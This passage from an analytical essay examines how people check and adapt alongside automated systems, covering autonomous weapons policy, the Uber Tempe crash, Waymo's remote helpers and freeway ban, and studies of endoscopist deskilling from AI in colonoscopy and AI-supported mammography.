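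An army could end up with a similar arrangement without choosing it. The US Army has worked on a headset that shows soldiers tactical information, and has sought AI for it that could detect targets and make tactical predictions. At first the software would only give advice. But it could combine information from many sensors, and if it were usually right, a soldier who ignored it might put the whole squad at risk. Sparrow and Henschke expect that soldiers would eventually have to treat its advice as orders.

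Soldiers in a minotaur team would still adapt a great deal, because they would have to cross difficult ground, clear obstacles and deal with damaged equipment, all of which robots do badly. They would have less chance to decide that the goal itself no longer made sense. Their ability to check the machine would suffer more than their ability to adapt, because they would rarely know enough to dispute its choice of target and would take a serious risk by doing so.

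Sparrow and Henschke base this forecast on technological trends and civilian workplaces, and offer no measurements of military teams. They accept that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is exaggerated. A squad directed by an AI might look like a minotaur when viewed alone, but like part of a centaur if human officers command the AI. They think machine direction could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives, but they find it troubling that machines might send people to their deaths.

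Exercises could help distinguish the two kinds of team. In a working centaur, people sometimes overrule the machine and are right often enough to justify it. If they never overrule it, either the machine made no errors in the exercise or the people were not an effective check.

### The military case for more autonomy

Speed is the main reason to let weapons fire without waiting for approval. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have rocket and missile defences with an on-the-loop mode like Patriot's. An enemy's autonomous weapons might create the same need for speed in other kinds of fighting. Scharre also sees a danger in machines reacting to each other at such speeds, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of almost 10 percent in the Dow Jones index within minutes. Regulators responded with measures that halt trading when prices fall too fast,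 but nobody can impose such a halt on both sides in a war.

Jamming is another reason. An enemy may cut the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and communication is also difficult underwater. Scharre describes three ways to program a vehicle for this situation:

- In the "fail-safe" setting, it attacks only targets that a person has already approved.
- In the "fail-dangerous" setting, it may also use limited force to defend itself.
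- In the "fail-deadly" setting, it may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

In the fail-deadly setting, a weapon keeps choosing targets after it loses its communications link, and nobody can check those choices or respond to changes on the ground until the link returns. Scharre doubts that armed forces need this setting for offensive attacks. Jam-resistant links work over short distances, so a person in a nearby vehicle could often still approve targets.

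Scharre wrote in 2015 that it was already technically possible for one person to control several aircraft, which would let a force with few pilots operate many drones. But the operator then has to divide their attention among more aircraft. If 20 drones each propose one target a minute, a single operator has an average of three seconds for each decision. Chess players have much more time than that even in the fast games where, according to Scharre, they add nothing.

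The war in Ukraine could provide evidence of how much autonomy helps. Sparrow and Henschke, citing a 2022 newspaper report, write that Ukraine's military had reportedly taken significant steps towards letting computers allocate targets. Federal Budget IQ, which covers federal spending, describes the fighting in Ukraine and elsewhere as a real-world laboratory for autonomous vehicles. Neither source gives measured results. Analysts would need hit rates for drones with and without autonomy under similar jamming, and a count of attacks on wrong targets, to judge the benefit. Judging the effect on operators would also require knowing how often they stopped a bad attack and how well they could still fly without the automation.

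### Congress and the new command

In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

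The draft tries to make human judgment more concrete by specifying what a weapon must have:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way for them to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- adequate monitoring data;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

These features would help operators check a weapon, but they do not guarantee that anyone can use them well. Manual control, for example, is useful only to people who have learned to operate the weapon by hand and have kept up the skill. Making a commander responsible for an attack also does not ensure that anyone has time to check it.

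The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon recorded the wrong targets that operators rejected, as well as those they approved, it could start to measure how well people check these systems. Notes on what operators did in unexpected situations would provide some evidence of how they adapt. The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that these weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

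The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but prohibits their use for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, called for strong safeguards in the defence bill itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions and considers the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

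The committee's rules had not become law by early December. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has sections on autonomy in unmanned vessels and on autonomous defences against small drones. Its titles on procurement and research contain no section on human judgment. The rules could be in another part of the bill, so it is unclear whether Congress dropped them.

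On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that requires the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability.

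A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its bill would permit a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but Federal Budget IQ noted that the House committee's version lacked this language. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to work with industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly. It includes the aim to "operationalize adaptation" but does not mention human judgment. The memo also set a 4 December deadline for directing the services to create robotics career fields. Dedicated careers could help with one problem Hawley found in Patriot units, where operators moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. But if the machines select nearly all the targets,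 even a long career may give operators little practice at judging targets themselves.

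## Safety drivers and remote helpers for self-driving cars

Companies that develop self-driving cars have given people two jobs. A safety driver, who is there mainly as a check on the software, sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. A remote helper, who is there mainly to help the car adapt, sits in an office, possibly on another continent, and gives advice when a car with nobody at the wheel encounters something its software cannot interpret.

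### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and a safety driver was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

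| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never predicts that she will cross | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
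| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her in time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

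Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver that the delay had begun. If the car could not avoid a collision within the software's braking limit, it would only slow gradually, and Uber relied on the driver to brake hard enough to soften the impact.

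Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere and might send conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

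### What the safety driver was doing

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, but she looked up with about one second left.

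About 19 minutes earlier, the software had announced that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. She could respond to an announced handover but missed an error that came without warning. This is only one takeover, but it shows why a good record of takeovers is weak evidence of how well someone is watching.

Uber had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, and the drivers routinely met such pedestrians on the road. The crash was therefore a failure in the checking role. Because it did not involve a surprise that only a person could handle, it provides almost no evidence about how well safety drivers adapt to situations nobody foresaw.

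The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, which means watching a system too little because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. But she put the phone in place before the trip began, against company rules, so boredom during that drive cannot be the whole explanation. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed earlier video of her, so it is unknown whether her attention had declined over those 73 trips or whether her own driving had become worse.

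### How Uber relied on one person

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording simpler, the company gave both jobs to the driver and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person had also watched the road and had reminded the driver what the job was. The driver also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

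A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Uber therefore knew before the crash that some drivers were breaking the policy, but the count does not measure how common phone use was, because supervisors mostly checked drivers who were already under suspicion.

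Uber therefore made the driver the last safeguard without checking whether drivers were watching. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car again and monitored their attention in real time. It also removed the braking delay and changed how the software tracks people. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact, earlier than the NTSB expected even an attentive person to react.

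### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Ordinary drivers of cars with Level 2 automation do a job similar to a safety driver's. The automation steers and responds to slowing traffic but needs constant supervision. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on such systems were part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

A four-week field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed the same drivers over time, so it can help show how attention changes as people get used to a system, which two crashes cannot. Reagan and colleagues published the results in 2021. Ten of the drivers used a Volvo that could keep itself in the centre of its lane. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both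 hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start.

The group was small, and the researchers measured visible behaviour rather than missed hazards. A driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. But the direction of the change suggests that a driver's first week with a system is a poor guide to how closely they will supervise it later.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when a driver has stopped paying attention and to alert the driver. A camera that confirms a driver's eyes are on the road still cannot show whether the driver would notice the software heading for the wrong gap in the traffic.

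### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote helpers. Waymo's letter in reply describes a process that the car starts:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when the software could proceed confidently without help.
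2. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available helper who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The software keeps driving and looking for its own answer, which it usually finds before the helper replies.
4. Otherwise, the helper provides information or suggests a path, typically within seconds.
5. The software accepts or rejects the suggestion, and the helper moves on to the next car in the queue.

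Some requests to remote helpers are simple, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Others are for a path around an obstacle. The helpers do not steer or brake, and Waymo does not rely on them to prevent collisions, because the software has to do that without waiting for a reply. In one example, a car checked a helper's suggested route against what was happening on the road and delayed following it because a cyclist was about to cross.

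Companies set different limits on how remote staff can control a car. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but it had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Senator Markey.

Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo 2026). That is one helper for roughly 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once and not every helper can answer every question. About half of the helpers were in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. Waymo refused to tell Markey its official staffing ratio or how often helpers receive requests, calling both trade secrets.

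A shared pool of helpers may avoid part of the problem Bainbridge described, in which operators lose skills they rarely use. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour a helper was on duty. Even if each car rarely needs help, one helper may see more unusual situations in a month than a safety driver would in years. But Waymo reports that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves. If the fleet grows faster than the number of helpers, the helpers will still get plenty of practice, though increasingly on the cases that are hardest for the software.

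Waymo tests helpers on simulations built from real events, retrains them every six months and measures how quickly and correctly they answer. Waymo therefore measures part of their ability to help cars adapt, but its letter gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether that ability has improved or declined. Senator Markey's office (2026) found significant differences in safety practices across the industry and criticised the companies' lack of transparency. The full report argued that a fully driverless vehicle needs far more rigorous remote assistance than one with a person behind the wheel.

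### When many cars need help at once

One helper can serve dozens of cars only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other vehicles to swerve around them.

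The software's designers had anticipated dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the blackout also caused a surge of requests that created a backlog, and cars stood still while they waited.

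Such a system can fail quickly when cars ask for help more often. If *N* cars each send *q* requests a minute, and each request takes a helper *t* minutes, the work keeps *Nqt* helpers busy. Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area during the day and evening. If each request took 30 seconds and every car asked once every ten minutes, the requests would occupy about 41 helpers. At one request every five minutes, they would occupy about 83, more than the roughly 70 that Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. The queue would then keep growing until the cars asked less often or more helpers arrived. Waymo has not published the real rates, so these numbers only illustrate how requests could outstrip the available helpers.

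Stopped cars also create more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so one might have to move before another could. A helper who deals with each car separately may give a car otherwise sensible advice that it has no room to follow.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with state regulators, gives the most detailed public account of the effects. Waymo's cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96 percent of these cases the car eventually drove on, leaving about 64 that somebody had to retrieve. Waymo gave KQED a matching total, reported in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), saying that its own crews or tow trucks recovered 62 cars and first responders moved two. The city, however, counted at least four incidents in which first responders had to move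 a car.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another held up a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city warns that its records undercount the problems, because staff were busy with the emergency, and that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

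So the helpers Waymo had provided for unusual situations became the bottleneck when one occurred. Waymo noted in its filing that nobody can be certain, without an expert review of each stop, that a car needed a helper's assistance to continue. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and did not adjust them in time for a much larger fleet.

The people who adapted were mostly outside Waymo. Firefighters moved cars, dispatchers stayed on the phone, and the mayor contacted the company directly. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, city officials and Waymo agreed at a March 2026 hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

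Waymo has since updated its software so that cars have more information about power cuts and cross dark intersections more decisively. It also says it can now bring in more staff during a large incident, but at the hearing it could not say how many. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut phone networks as well as power, and a software update for dark traffic lights would not help with blocked roads or lost phone service.

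### When a car does not know it needs help

When the cars handle more situations without remote help, the queue of requests gets shorter, but people see fewer of the cars' decisions. Cars that send requests too readily block the streets while they wait, but if they send them too rarely, the software acts on its mistakes before anyone has looked at them.

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem to the blackout on 5 November 2026, when three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated entries into work zones and a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles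 found that the company's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard" and barred them on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction covers both carrying passengers and driverless testing. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had offered freeway trips, its second such pause of the year.

It is unclear whether any of these cars asked for help before entering the closures. If they did, either a helper gave bad advice or the software did not follow good advice. If they did not, the remote helpers could not have prevented the mistake, because Waymo's helpers watch only cars that have asked for help. A safety driver might have seen the cones and braked.

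Waymo's design removes the person who would continuously check for mistakes the software makes confidently. A person becomes involved only after the software detects its own uncertainty, so any mistakes it is wrongly confident about stay hidden. Three cars entered the same closure, which also fits Scharre's warning, made about Patriot batteries, that identical software can repeat one mistake wherever it runs.

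Not having people watch every car all the time may be a smaller loss than it seems. Waymo would need thousands of people for that job, which the driver in Tempe did badly, and laboratory experiments suggest that many of them would also miss rare errors. Uber's test cars were in what Hawley calls the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation. Waymo is trying to get out of it by making the machine good enough to need no supervisor. The bar on freeway driving is evidence that it had not yet succeeded, at least in construction zones.

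Other people do some checking, but only afterward. Police officers, road workers, regulators and people with phones noticed what the cars were doing, and the state changed the rules, much as commanders did after the Patriot shootdowns. This can stop a mistake from recurring, but only after the first few cars have made it.

A car could also get warnings from outside its own sensors. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software. The notices would alert a car to a closed street even if its cameras had misread the scene, much as the independent pressure gauge revealed the faulty temperature sensor in the chemical plant. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative could not commit to adding them.

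### How the cars compare with human drivers

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. KQED reported a company figure of 88 percent for San Francisco alone.

Differences this large make it hard to argue that every driverless car needs a safety driver. But they come from the company's own analyses, and they depend on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Deaths are also too rare to compare reliably. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or roughly one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles of human driving would result in only one or two deaths.

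An average over all those miles can hide poor performance in rare conditions, and Waymo gave both figures months before the construction-zone incidents of November. The comparison also measures the combined effect of the software, the helpers and Waymo's choice of roads, so it cannot show how much the helpers contribute. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

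## Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy

Researchers have directly measured how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI, both before and after they started using it. Waymo's crash record cannot show how well people would perform without the software.

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, called an endoscopist, guides the tube to the far end of the bowel, then slowly pulls it back while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI systems analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

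The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people. Finding one of a patient's four adenomas counts the same as finding all four.

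A doctor who checks the AI has to dismiss boxes the system draws in error and find the growths it missed, which requires the skill of spotting growths unaided. Doctors also have to adapt, such as when they guide the tube through a bowel with unusual anatomy or deal with unexpected bleeding. The detection rate does not measure how well they do this.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors used to AI still regularly worked without it. The researchers compared diagnostic examinations done without AI in about the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They left out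 the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. After its introduction, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations performed without AI, or 22.4 percent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

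After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were about 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The data are consistent with a reduction of 11 to 47 percent.

Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, before (an average of 0.062 per examination) as after (0.063). They found six cancers before and eight after. Such growths are too rare for these figures to rule out a modest decline in detection, but the figures show no sign that doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths.

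Much of the fall in detection came from one centre, where the rate started highest, at 39.7 percent, and dropped the most, to 27.6 percent. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. However, detection fell at all four centres, and removing the one with the largest fall is bound to weaken the result.

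Doctors could not reach the end of the bowel in four examinations before AI and eight after, too few for a statistical test. This is the only figure with some bearing on difficult anatomy, so it is unknown whether the doctors became worse at handling unusual anatomy or complications.

### Why detection might have fallen

The fall has several possible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern.

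| Explanation | What it predicts | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors lost skill | Lower detection without AI, lasting after AI is gone | Lower detection without AI, but no data from after AI was gone |
| Doctors changed their habits or made less effort | Lower detection without AI, with a quick recovery once they stop using it | The same |
| The patients had fewer adenomas | Lower detection with and without AI, shrinking after adjustment for patient differences | Lower detection in both, but adjustment barely changed the result |
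| Doctors were busier | Lower detection with and without AI, and probably quicker inspections | Lower detection in both, but no data on inspection times |
| Doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas | Fewer adenomas among the patients left for examination without AI | The system switched on and off by date, so doctors did not choose |

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before AI was introduced. In *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 randomised trials, the system used in Poland raised detection by about 26 percent in relative terms. An increase of that size would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4 to almost 36 percent. If they had only become worse at noticing polyps on the screen, the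 AI's boxes should have made up for much of the loss.

Different patients or a heavier workload could lower detection both on days with AI and on days without it. So could careless handling of the camera, because AI cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold. But the fall on AI days could be due to chance, since the adjusted odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02.

The mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised detection, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older, so it may have missed smaller differences. The reason for the examination was also unknown for 37 percent of patients.

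Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and said doctors may have been tired or rushed as a result. He also doubted that clinicians with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

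Budzyń and colleagues similarly defend the study by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period for reasons unrelated to AI. But if their skills were that stable, a rapid loss of skill because of AI is also less plausible. The doctors also had plenty of unaided practice, since they still did at least 648 examinations without AI in the later period. A change in habits or effort therefore fits better than deskilling through lack of practice. Gan and Gan, who use the result to motivate a model of how organisations maintain checking skill, note that the study cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients.

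In a letter responding to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. Endoscopists might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether doctors improved at anything else.

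In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that the study's detection rate left out serrated polyps, some of which can also lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the decline might be larger for serrated polyps, because spotting them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for well-designed trials.

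### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients from those rooms with as many similar patients from the other rooms. Adenoma detection without AI improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations before AI arrived, and did not change significantly among the rest.

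This is much longer than three months, but general improvement over three years could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI is taken away. The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

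| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that AI may weaken unaided detection only temporarily. Yuichi Mori co-authored both the Polish study, which is the main evidence for a decline, and the Norwegian study, which is some of the best evidence against a lasting one.

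The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the odds could have fallen by up to about a quarter. These doctors also did not find more polyps with AI, and if they paid little attention to its boxes, they had little chance to become dependent on them. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, and their improvement could have masked a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The measure ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to those.

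All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the study could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of time. A randomised crossover trial, which Budzyń and colleagues recommend, would vary the order and could also track how detection changes with the number of days since a doctor last used AI. If detection recovered quickly, that would suggest habit, while a slow or incomplete recovery would suggest lost skill.

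Results for trainees are limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better when working independently than those who had trained conventionally. Bainbridge feared the opposite for recruits who never learn to do a job by hand.

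Reviews published in autumn 2026 show how little evidence there is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy studies inconsistent.

### Where doctors look

A 2022 eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues may explain the Polish result. When AI was on, endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance over the screen and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically.

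If doctors keep this habit when the AI is off, they will miss more polyps. The experiment compared their gaze with and without AI, so it does not show whether months of use change how they search afterwards. GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which real-time feedback about looking towards the edges of the screen increased adenoma detection without lengthening inspections. This supports the idea that gaze affects detection and suggests a way to train gaze, but the trial did not test whether AI had changed where the doctors looked.

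### Detection while the AI is working

Any loss without AI has to be weighed against what AI adds when it is on. The pooled analysis of 48 trials, with almost 39,000 patients, found that several systems raised adenoma detection. Newer trials have had mixed results, especially where doctors already found many adenomas:

- Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant increase only among patients with a positive stool test, mostly from tiny adenomas.
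- *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports no additional benefit for highly experienced doctors in outpatient practices.
- A trial of 1,373 patients in *Late-breaking trials in IBD* found adenomas in 54.7 percent of examinations with AI and 53.9 percent without. AI did help doctors find serrated polyps, in 9 percent of examinations compared with 6 percent.

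Budzyń and colleagues argue that such trials may overestimate the benefit. If doctors in a trial alternate between working with and without AI, and using AI makes them worse at working without it, the comparison group will perform worse than doctors who have never used AI.

A large study of American veterans' hospitals avoids this problem because its comparison hospitals had not yet received AI. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee randomly chose which hospitals would get it first (*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, 2026). Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 without it.

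The detection figure for hospitals with AI includes any examinations in which doctors left it off. If detection fell in those, the gain in the others more than offset the drop. But the researchers could not tell which examinations had used AI, so they could not measure unaided detection, and they describe the risk of deskilling as undetermined. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed worried about relying on AI too much. The veterans' health system has since decided to buy the devices for all its hospitals.

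Finding more adenomas does not necessarily lead to fewer cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction in bowel cancer or deaths from it, and that many of the extra adenomas are tiny. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises the more serious concern that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the patients were not randomly assigned, so those in the rooms without AI may already have had more cancers. In the veterans' study, cancer detection did not differ significantly between hospitals with and without AI.

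The evidence that AI improves care is stronger in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each X-ray in standard screening, while in the AI group software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

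| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to show that AI was not substantially worse on this measure, and it did.

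ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44 percent less reading work for radiologists. This saves scarce staff time, but radiologists also get less practice unless they use that time to read other images. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so its results do not show how well radiologists read images alone after working with AI.

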